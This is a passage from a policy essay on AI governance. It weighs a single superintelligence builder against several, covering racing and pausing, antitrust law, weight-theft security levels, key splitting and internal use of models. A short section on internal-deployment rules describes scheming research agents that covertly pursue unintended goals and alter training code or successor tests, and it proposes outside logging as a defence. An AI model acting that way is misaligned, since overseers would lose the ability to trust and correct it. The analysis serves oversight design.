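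Aschenbrenner also relies on a lead, and expects the United States to "cash in" part of it on safety if necessary. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that this assumes the US government would make safety an important goal. They see little sign of that in the Trump administration, which has announced that it wants global dominance in AI. Aschenbrenner must also assume that China would let the United States get that far ahead.

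### The Manhattan Trap

Advocates of a US race to build superintelligence usually assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that, if both are true, racing would be extremely dangerous.

If superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have good reason to attack the American project before it succeeded. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid a serious risk of war in only three ways:

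1. China does not understand what superintelligence could do. But then China is not racing, and the main reason for an American race disappears.
2. The project stays secret. This is unlikely, because it would need enormous data centres, a great deal of electricity and many researchers.
3. China thinks it has a good chance of winning. But then the race is close, and the United States has no time to spare for safety.

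The third possibility is a serious problem for the lead argument. A lead long enough to allow caution could provoke an attack, and shortening it to be less provocative would leave no time for caution. Spying creates a similar problem, because leaks from the project would help China keep up, but preventing them would give China more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman add that a state that won the race might lose control of its AI, or lose its democracy to the few people who commanded the AI. Since an advantage big enough to overwhelm every other army would probably require extremely fast AI progress, researchers would have little time to develop ways to control it.

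Racing might still be rational if the other side were going to race anyway. In one example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. An agreement backed by inspections that reduced the chance of China building it to below 10% would make holding back the better choice.

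Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate it with these values for one state. (Their own table lists the column player's value first.)

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

If p is the chance that the other state holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. Even imperfect inspections could give a state that much confidence.

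The result depends heavily on how much a state values winning alone. If it valued this at 9 instead of 2, it would hold back only if it were more than 50% confident that the other side would not race. At 10 or above, it would race whatever it expected the other side to do. A leader who thinks his country could win without a war, control its superintelligence and keep its government intact might well choose a number that high. Katzke and Futerman's argument is therefore most persuasive to people who already take these dangers seriously.

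### Sabotage as a brake

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of attack could help keep the peace. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state avoids destabilising AI projects because it expects rivals to sabotage them, probably with cyberattacks. They compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence and say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not recommending attacks. They contrast MAIM with calls for one state to seize a monopoly through superintelligence.

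A single national project would be an obvious target. Katzke and Futerman warn that concentrating the work to secure it would make it easier to stop with one attack. This weakness helps MAIM work, because rivals cannot deter a project they cannot damage. But a government that wanted a safe lead would protect its project as well as it could, and the better the protection, the less MAIM would restrain that government.

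Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that states would act on such threats. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear power's data centres over work that looks harmless. These doubts make preventive war less likely and MAIM less reliable as a way to slow the race.

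Clear evidence that a rival was pulling far ahead might dispel the doubts. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and that an AI race would add to existing tensions over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence. If he is right, China would have less reason to attack, but the United States would also have less reason to race.

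China may not be racing to superintelligence at all. Rendall and colleagues find little public evidence that it is, and cite research that attributes the story of a race mainly to American sources, including technology companies that benefit from it. They also note that the US government has let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China, which a country in an all-out race would be unlikely to do. But China might start racing if it believed the United States was, and a Manhattan Project for AGI would be strong evidence of that.

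### Slowing several developers

A government can slow its own AI companies without merging them. Forethought suggests requiring companies to get a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei called that June for mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Common rules apply even to companies that would never slow down voluntarily. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's *Plan A* starts with an international deal.

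Rules meant to slow the race have to apply to every developer at once. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were unavailable for several weeks while the company complied with export controls. Restricting only one company's models in this way mostly gives its competitors time to catch up.

Companies could also agree to slow down together, but they have found this difficult, as *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all laboratories to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory paused, because none could be confident that the others would. In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

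If Anthropic's offer is sincere, the company is in a trust dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, which is a harder problem because each company would do best by continuing while the others stopped. Inspections alone can solve a trust dilemma, since companies only need to know that the others have stopped, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires penalties.

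Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, propose a scheme that ties pauses to test results. In the day-45 case, it would work as follows:

1. A company tests its model and finds that it can break into power stations.
2. The company pauses work on the model.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers study the ability and develop safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

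If developers agreed to stop whenever one of them discovered a dangerous ability, the company that found it would not need a lead, because its rivals would stop too. But telling them about the discovery would reveal that the ability was within reach, and a developer outside the agreement might hear of it and speed up. More information also makes a race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The notice to rivals should therefore say enough for them to recognise the danger without explaining how to produce it.

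### The pacing proposals of 2026

In late July 2026, soon after the attack on Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signers included Amodei and two other Anthropic founders, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. The letter did not propose a merger or name anyone to set the pace.

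In a September statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on all the leading laboratories to immediately set up a mutually agreed pacing framework.

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* summarises his three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies, companies in democratic countries would coordinate their safety standards, and governments would eventually reach global agreements. He also wrote that regulating every leading American company would be the most effective way to control the pace, because it would cover those unwilling to cooperate.

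Other AI executives responded quickly. Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed versions of the proposal within hours. The White House accord later that month did not set a common pace.

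Critics questioned whether the companies should decide the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that strict rules would burden new companies more than established ones. It also reported that Anthropic was paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. An evaluator with that much to lose may hesitate to recommend a halt, so it would be better for a regulator or a common fund to pay its fees.

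### Antitrust law

The companies also risk breaking the law if they agree to slow down. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually treat a deal between competitors to limit output as illegal without considering its benefits. Felstead explains that the risk depends on how the companies arrange a pause.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
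| Each company decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals can continue |
| Each company contracts with the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Moderate | One company's failed test still stops its competitors |
| The companies sign a pausing agreement | High | A court may treat it as an illegal limit on output |
| A law requires companies to pause | Largely none | Congress has to pass it |

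Commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating make a pause more effective, but they also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. Courts may also reject safety as a defence. Engineers once argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies because the possible harm is so much greater, but the companies could spend years in litigation before finding out. If they lost, they could also have to pay triple damages.

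According to Holland & Knight, existing legal protection for joint research would only partly cover these arrangements. Amodei therefore asked for an antitrust waiver that would let the companies discuss joint limits. His request was still controversial in October, when *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's push for an exemption a ruse.

The federal government has shown little interest in slowing AI. Trump rejected the idea in September, fearing that the United States would lose ground to China, and the Super Intelligence Force began work in October without discussing new laws.

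Antitrust law does not make a single builder the easier option. A merger of the leading AI companies would create the kind of monopoly the law is meant to prevent, so it would probably need an exemption too. If Congress has to act in either case, it could instead pass a common limit, which would keep the companies separate and let a public body set the pace.

### Which powers would the builder need?

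Slowing the race requires an authority over every developer that might race ahead. It could allow only one developer to continue or hold them all to the same limit. A national authority can do either at home, but foreign developers would remain free to continue. A treaty could bind them too, and it would need much the same inspections whether it allowed one developer or limited them all.

During very rapid progress, a single builder is easier for a regulator to monitor and stop than several. If five companies are approaching a dangerous ability, the regulator has to understand and stop all five projects, perhaps within days. This is a good argument for fewer builders if regulators can't keep up, but the advantage has to outweigh the loss of rivals who might expose bad practice.

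The regulator's advantage disappears if the builder writes its own rules. The builder would then decide whether a discovery was serious enough to justify using up its lead, and it would have all the reasons for delay described above.

The race would get worse if the builder kept all the profits, because a country or company that expects to get nothing if it loses has more reason to cut corners. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this is a higher level of enmity (e). MacAskill's plan addresses this by giving countries outside the project a share of the income if they respect its limit. The builder still needs enough money to do the work and survive a pause, but a government or a group of member states could pay it a fixed budget without letting it own what it builds.

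## Does protecting model weights require a single builder?

A developer can lose its lead if a rival steals its model weights. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones. A Chinese company that copied the newest American weights could close that gap at once.

Theft also defeats most rules on building and use. A thief doesn't need to train a model, so limits on training have no effect, and a licensing board can't stop someone who never applies for a licence. Many of a model's safeguards are part of its weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove them and distribute an unrestricted version. Running the stolen model would be cheap. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research organisation RAND, cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4, but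 estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent for about 750 words.

### How secure are the leading developers?

RAND defines five security levels (SL) by the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making untargeted or moderate efforts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
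| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

A developer has to defend against many kinds of attack at once. RAND lists 38, including stolen passwords, bribery, tampering with suppliers' equipment and armed break-ins. Strong software security is not enough if an employee is corrupt. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts it interviewed disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought its SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

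Estimates of developers' security levels are informal. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, thought most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A later assessment, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts them broadly at SL3, which is not designed to stop states. It also reports that in April 2026 unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Such access is less serious than copying the model's weights, because the company can cut it off.

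Thiergart co-leads a task force that wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its draft standard, described in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The developer would keep its weights in an isolated enclave that ran only approved code, and hardware would limit how fast data could leave. If the limit were 1 megabyte a second, copying a 10-terabyte model would take about 116 days.

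This limit works only if the model's useful output is much smaller than its weights, so it suits a model doing research inside a laboratory better than one serving millions of customers. Thiergart listed as an open question whether developers could keep running models at all under SL5. *Implications of the AI security gap* estimates that companies are at least several years from even a minimal version, and predicts that this kind of security will slow research a lot.

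### The case for guarding one project

A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and it could spend more on each of them. It would probably also work closely with the government and receive state protection. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's research note on a single Western project, accept that these advantages would make the project's weights harder to steal, other things being equal.

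Developers seem to need some state help. Thiergart and colleagues call their staff vetting scheme the strongest feasible private substitute for government clearance, but aren't sure it is strong enough. The US government also has better encryption equipment than their standard requires, and a programme for buying chips from trusted factories. But government contractors can use both, so a company could get this help without merging with its competitors. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level.

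Hadshar and Davidson give three reasons why a merger might not make theft less likely:

- A single project would be a larger prize. It could draw stronger attacks, and draw them earlier, before its defences were ready.
- A very large project would have many weak points of its own. Hadshar imagines three laboratories with 100 employees each, which the government merges and expands to 1,000 people. A spy would then have more than three times as many people to bribe.
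- The government could provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them. Hadshar and Davidson concede that inspectors might find it hard to check whether companies complied.

They are more confident that a merger would protect weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has great resources and would have an even stronger motive to steal from a project built to beat it.

One reader of the note objected that several projects would be only as secure as the weakest of them, and that more people would know enough to leak something. Hadshar replied that the test should be whether each project is secure enough for the danger, even if a single project would be more secure. She expected that the US government could provide SL4, and perhaps SL5, to two to five projects.

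Her estimate is plausible for SL4 but much less certain for SL5, which RAND thought nobody could yet achieve even once. The estimate also depends on which resources are scarce. The government could reuse a good design for a secure data centre five times at little extra cost, but five projects might have to compete for a limited number of experienced counter-intelligence officers.

### A worked example

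Suppose four projects each have a 10% chance of having their weights stolen, and the thefts are independent. The chance that no weights are stolen is 0.9⁴, or 66%, so the chance of at least one theft is 34%. By this measure, a single project is safer if its own chance of theft is below 34%, which could be as much as three times the chance for each of the four.

The comparison changes considerably if the four projects share a weakness, such as a flaw in a chip they all use, or if one of them is careless.

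| Four projects | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|
| 10% each, independent | 34% |
| 10% each, including a 5% chance of a shared flaw that exposes all four | 23% |
| 10% each, entirely from a shared flaw | 10% |
| Three at 5% and one at 30%, independent | 40% |
| All four at 5%, independent | 19% |

A shared flaw makes it less likely that any model is stolen, but more likely that all four are stolen together. To avoid this, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between sites. The careless project in the fourth row supports the reader's point about the weakest project, but bringing it up to the others' standard would cut the risk from 40% to 19% without closing any project.

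The example also assumes that a merger leaves the attackers' behaviour unchanged. RAND notes that the total chance of theft rises with the number of attempts. Suppose each serious attempt has a 10% chance of success, and four foreign agencies each attack a different company. If the companies merge and all four agencies attack the merged project, the chance of theft is still 34%. Merging then helps only if it improves the defences. If the larger prize draws six attempts, the chance of theft rises to 47%. If there are six attempts but better defences halve each one's chance of success, the chance of theft falls to 26%.

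Some models would also do more harm than others if stolen. Suppose theft of the best model would do 100 units of harm, and theft of the others 40, 20 and 10. If each model has a 10% chance of being stolen and the harms add up, the expected harm is 17 units. A single project with a model as good as the best one would reduce the expected harm only if its chance of theft were below 17%, half the original figure. If its extra computing power produced a model whose theft would do 150 units of harm, the chance would have to be below about 11%.

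These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. But the example shows that the number of projects alone is a poor guide to the risk. A merger reduces the risk if the improvement in security outweighs the additional attackers it draws and the higher value of what they can steal.

### Splitting the key

A developer can encrypt a model's stored weights and split the key among several holders, which makes it harder for any one person to release the model. Shamir's Secret Sharing is the method suggested in Forethought's newsletter edition of MacAskill's plan.

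1. The key is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it.
2. The developer picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x.
3. Each holder gets one point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16).
4. Any two holders can draw the line through their points and read off the 7. One holder alone can draw lines through her point in every direction, so she can't tell which is right.

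Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing. MacAskill's six-of-nine arrangement requires a fifth-degree curve instead of a line. If spies had an independent 10% chance of stealing each founder's share, their chance of collecting six would be about 1 in 16,000. Any four founders could also keep the model locked by refusing to take part.

Splitting the key does not protect running copies of the model, which makes them the better target for a thief. Thiergart and colleagues would therefore require chips that resist and detect tampering. Splitting the key also doesn't stop enough key holders from agreeing to a reckless release, or people with permission to run the model from misusing it.

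It matters who controls access to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues would require two authorised people to approve sensitive operations on the weights, but both could work for the developer. That would stop a lone spy, but probably not a director who ordered both to approve. An outside holder would be a better check. In the day-45 case, the licensing board could hold a key share required to unlock the saved copy of the dangerous model. The laboratory would also have to delete its unencrypted copies, and inspectors would have to confirm that it had.

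This arrangement would also work with several builders. Five companies could each give the board a necessary share of their own key, and a thief who stole the board's shares would still need the companies' shares.

Protecting the weights might be harder for an international project that divided its computers among several countries, as MacAskill's would. The draft SL5 standard would require each enclave to be in a single facility with no direct network connection to any other enclave, and large transfers would travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it impossible to spread a training run across distant sites. The founders might therefore have to choose between dividing the computers for a run among countries and fully protecting the weights.

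### Copying without theft of weights

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers and training another model on them, a technique called distillation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models, partly through proxy services that hid where the requests came from. Neither a guarded enclave nor a split key prevents this. A single builder could watch its customers more closely than several competing companies could, but it would face the same problem if it sold access to its best model.

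Research methods are even harder to guard than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that a developer cannot isolate them in a single file, and that a spy can learn some of them from a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. According to The Cipher Brief's *The Front Line of the AI Race*, the former Google engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than a thousand confidential documents about the company's AI supercomputers to a personal account while building AI companies in China. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

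A merger could make this kind of theft worse, because it would bring together the best methods of several companies, and one well-placed spy could learn them all. The project could keep its teams apart to prevent that, but it would then lose some of the benefit of merging. Thiergart thinks the strict separation typical of secret government programmes would reduce AI developers' productivity too much.

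### Who should control the copies?

The risk of theft justifies strict control over where copies of a dangerous model are, who can move them and who can run them. This control is part of the power over use, and it has to cover deliberate release too, since guarding a model is pointless once its developer has published the weights. The risk of theft may also justify limiting the number of builders to the number a government can protect. If Hadshar is right, that limit would be between two and five. If the government could protect only one project well enough, security would be a good reason for a sole builder.

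Even if protecting model weights did require a single builder, that would be a poor reason to let the builder set its own security rules. Strong security slows research, so a builder that was behind schedule would be tempted to relax it. The best argument for keeping outsiders away is that every inspector is another person who might leak or be a spy. Some of RAND's experts wanted only a few dozen people to have access to the weights. But an inspector can check locks, staff vetting and networks without having that access. RAND's benchmarks require outside reviews from SL2 upwards, and from SL3 they add an elite external team that tries to break in.

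Ownership gives a builder some reason to be careful, because a company that loses its weights may lose much of what it spent on them. But if a stolen model helped someone attack a power station, the company would bear only part of the harm. An owner that earns money from customers also has a reason to offer more ways to access the model. A separate fund could own the model and receive the income without holding a copy, and its contract with the builder could include a large penalty for losing the weights.

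## Must a sole builder also control use and profits?

Protecting a model's weights doesn't require the builder to own the model or choose its users. Many plans for a single project give the builder both powers anyway, and there are serious arguments for doing so.

### Reasons to keep the powers together

Dangerous uses are easiest to refuse when the builder controls all access to its model. A builder that runs the model only on its own computers can reject a request to break into a power station. If ten companies sell the model, all ten have to reject the request. If each did so 95% of the time, independently of the others, a customer who tried all ten would have about a 40% chance of finding one that accepted.

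Bostrom also compares rapid AI progress to a military campaign, in which field commanders have to use their own judgement because nobody can run a war by issuing regulations. On this view, the people who know a model best have to decide how to use it.

Sales could also pay for the project. Bostrom doubts that many governments could afford their share of a project large enough to lead the world, whereas private investors might cover the cost if they expected profits. A builder with many customers is also harder for one government to coerce, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests.

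A share of the gains gives other states a reason to accept a ban on building AGI themselves. Bostrom doesn't think shares in an American company would persuade rivals to stop today, but they might make the rivals' projects smaller or less urgent. If it became overwhelmingly clear that racing could end in catastrophe, the prospect of a share might even persuade a rival to stop.

These arguments don't require the builder to make the final decision on use or to own the profits. The builder could keep the right to refuse customers while an outside board also had to approve them, so a dangerous use would have to get past both. A treaty could promise other states a share of the income at least as credibly as the builder could. The argument from speed is harder to answer, because a board that met once a month could not keep up with a model that changed every week. The board would need its own staff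 in the building and the authority to decide within hours.

### Davidson's Pre-Training Project

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's note on a single Western project, has proposed a builder with as few other powers as possible. Only his "Pre-Training Project" could increase the effective compute (the amount of computing, adjusted for better training methods) that Western developers use in pre-training. More than five private companies would turn its models into products.

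| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | Project |
| Assessing catastrophic risks | Project |
| Further training needed for those two jobs, including making AI agents that do research | Project |
| Adapting models for customers | Companies |
| Adding software that lets models use tools and complete long tasks | Companies |
| Selling products and access | Companies |
| Assessing the safety of particular uses | Companies |

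The project could do nothing else, so it could not steer the technology towards its own benefit, charge the public monopoly prices or use its profits and superhuman AI to influence politics. Forethought suggests similar limits, such as barring a single project from paying for advertisements or investing in media companies. The companies would compete to sell better products at lower prices, while Western developers would no longer race one another to train the largest model.

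This takes most of the power over use away from the builder, but some of it could return if the builder keeps the weights and the companies adapt them on its servers, because it can then watch their work and cut any of them off. If the companies receive copies instead, thieves have at least six more places to attack, and a careless company could train the safeguards away.

The project could also regain some of the profits. As the only supplier, it could charge the companies the monopoly price it is not allowed to charge the public, and the companies would pass the cost on. Governments face a similar problem with electricity networks and often cap what the network's owner can charge.

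The builder would still judge the safety of its own models. In the day-45 case, the project's staff would decide whether a model that can break into power stations was too dangerous to pass on. They would have less reason to approve it than an Authority that also sold the finished product, but they would still want their run to succeed, and their next budget might depend on it. Davidson says the project would be closely monitored but doesn't say by whom. He thinks more work is needed to establish whether anyone could reliably limit its power.

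Davidson's plan might make one kind of abuse easier to spot. Forethought worries that insiders at a single project could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, because few outsiders would have the skill to notice. Under his plan, engineers at several companies would work with the models every day and might find a hidden loyalty, though their chances would be much better if they had the weights.

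### Use inside the laboratory

Davidson would let the project make AI agents for its own research. Without them, it might soon fall behind a foreign rival that used them. But the builder would then be using its own models, perhaps months before any company or licensing board sees them.

Developers report that this kind of use is growing quickly. Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1% in February 2026. Anthropic reported these figures itself and used its own models to make the ratings.

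METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated the company's progress on benchmarks since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Lorica reports that it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

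In informal polls and interviews, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, which is much higher than the benchmark estimate. The benchmark estimate is a better guide, because people are poor judges of their own productivity and faster individual work may not speed up the whole company in proportion.

Even METR's assessment depended on Anthropic's cooperation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said the details could help other developers go faster. His reason is fair, but a sole builder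 could say the same about foreign rivals whenever anyone asked to see its research.

The models behind the acceleration were not on sale. The Indian Express lists three whose training finished between July and October 2026, and Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes them as better than any model the public has seen. Anthropic had strong competitors at the time, whereas a sole builder would have no commercial reason to release its best model at all. If it kept a model to itself for six months and progressed at 1.9 times the old rate, its private lead would equal more than 11 months of progress at the old rate.

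Anthropic also judges when its internal use has become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Its threshold is met when the rate of progress is roughly double the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation by AI is plausibly the cause. In its August risk report, Anthropic said its models had not reached that point. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early November the company's stock market filing said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed it. Earlier, in May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

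### What rules on internal use would have to cover

Laws on AI products can fail to cover a model that its developer uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts this with medicines, where companies have to submit trial plans and results to the American regulator before and during testing, well before anyone can buy the drug. When a model is used only internally, there are no customers to notice problems and no public criticism to make the company fix them.

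Some rules cover internal use. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes. In the EU, the code of practice for general-purpose models counts the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, but how far the AI Act covers models used internally is open to interpretation.

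Rules for a sole builder would have to go further, because no competitor would reveal what it was keeping back. They would need to do at least five things:

1. Apply from the first time anyone puts a saved copy to work, which may be halfway through a training run.
2. List the permitted purposes. The builder might use its models for research and safety tests, but not to plan lobbying, trade shares or help its directors keep their jobs.
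3. Limit how much computing the builder spends on running its own models. Inspectors can measure this even when they can't follow the research.
4. Require outside permission for the builder to keep using a model that it considers too dangerous for anyone else.
5. Give an outside body complete logs of what the models do, including any changes they make to training code or to the tests their successors must pass.

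The fifth rule is partly a defence against the models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A scheming research agent would be especially dangerous because it could influence how the next model is trained.

The list of purposes would be the hardest rule to enforce. An agent that can plan a year of experiments can also plan a campaign to extend the project's mandate. That might take only a few minutes of computing, and inspectors would have to search an enormous record for evidence of that planning. The limit on computing is cruder but more dependable, because it slows every internal use, including those the builder hides among legitimate ones.

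### Open global investment

Bostrom would let the builder control use and profits but spread ownership of the builder. In his open global investment model, one or more AGI companies sell shares to people, pension funds and governments around the world, while governments set the safety rules.

Bostrom's three classes of shares separate profits from votes. Anyone might buy the one-vote shares, but those with ten or 1,000 votes might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Founders could hold some of the 1,000-vote shares. If 90% of the shares carried one vote each, 9% carried ten and 1% carried 1,000, the holders of that last 1% would receive 1% of the profits and cast 85% of the votes. He offers these classes only as an illustration, and he would prefer both profits and votes to be widely distributed.

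Foreign governments could influence the company by buying shares, regulating its products at home or putting diplomatic pressure on the United States. Bostrom thinks that if it were a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to a wider mission, they could sue it for neglecting that mission. As a last resort, they could seize its data centres on their territory.

The model relies on ordinary property and company law, which Bostrom considers better tested than any institution designed specifically for AGI. The model is also close to the present situation, since several large AI developers and chip companies already sell shares to the public.

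### Against the Manhattan, CERN and Intelsat models

Bostrom compares his model with three public alternatives.

| Alternative | Main drawbacks, in his view | What he concedes to it |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Excludes 95.8% of the world's people; needs huge public funding; puts AGI inside the security state | No specific advantage |
| CERN | Needs public funding; slow to set up; an international staff makes secrets hard to keep | Fairer than a national project, and perhaps more acceptable to other great powers |
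| Intelsat | Needs a treaty and public funding; leaves out private investors | May seem more legitimate; members might avoid American tax on their profits |

He also admits that China might be more willing to close its projects for a body run by governments than for an American company. But he thinks a political change large enough to allow one might also allow the other.

The comparison somewhat favours his own model. He rightly doubts that governments would agree on a global treaty project, but the purest version of open investment would also be politically difficult. The United States would have to welcome investment from countries it now treats as rivals, perhaps waive sanctions and promise not to take the company over. The version that is easy to set up is close to today's market and would do much less to reassure rivals or share the gains.

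### How unequal would ownership be?

Bostrom supports his claim of fairness with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything.

| What people own | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| All wealth worldwide | 0.89 |
| All shares worldwide | 0.90–0.92 |
| A nationalised US project | 0.96 |

The middle figure is a guess, because standard databases don't measure global share ownership precisely. Bostrom starts from global wealth and adjusts upwards because shares are more concentrated than wealth as a whole. In the United States, the richest 1% own about 35% of wealth but 54% of publicly traded shares.

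The last figure is calculated as if every American had an equal stake in the nationalised project and nobody else had any. When a fraction p of the population owns everything in equal parts, the coefficient is 1 − p. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so the result is about 0.96. Bostrom thinks equal influence among Americans is optimistic, and if he is right, the true figure would be higher.

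Bostrom's estimate for open investment may also be optimistic, because it assumes that people would own the AGI company in the same proportions as they own shares generally. Founders and early investors often hold much more of a young company, and shares with 1,000 votes each would make control more unequal than profits. Some of the alternatives also do well under the same formula. A joint project that belonged equally to the citizens of countries with 15% of the world's population would score 0.85, better than Bostrom's estimate for his own model.

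He expects taxes to widen the gap in his model's favour, since governments in many countries would tax the company or its shareholders and spend the money on public services. Competition among several companies would also help, because customers would receive some of the gains as lower prices. A sole builder would offer no such benefit unless somebody regulated its prices.

### Wealth-weighted control

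If votes come with shares, rich people and rich countries have the most say in how the company uses AGI. Bostrom acknowledges that people in poorer countries would have very little influence, but says they might have even less under realistic alternatives such as a Manhattan Project or a privately held company. Governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people who can't afford them, and decide democratically how to vote.

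This is a good answer to supporters of nationalisation, but it doesn't show that votes should follow wealth, because the company could raise money by selling non-voting shares. Many investors would accept such shares if they trusted the people in charge. A government that had to borrow to buy influence would also be a weak defender of its citizens against a fund with hundreds of billions of dollars.

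Wide ownership can weaken the safety rules too. Bostrom wants political and economic elites to invest because they will then oppose a government takeover. But a minister who owned shares in the company would also lose money if an inspector halted its training. Officials who set or enforce the rules would therefore need to be barred from investing, and that would exclude some of the people whose support his model relies on most.

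### If the host state breaks its promises

A government that hosts the world's only AGI company will be tempted to take it over, especially if the company makes enormous profits or becomes essential to national defence. Foreign investors might then lose their income and their votes. They might expect this from the start and so keep their own countries' AGI projects running.

Bostrom offers several safeguards. The government could put its promises into laws and treaties. The company could hold some patents, model weights and data centres abroad, as oil companies protect assets from unstable governments. Local investors would lobby against confiscation.

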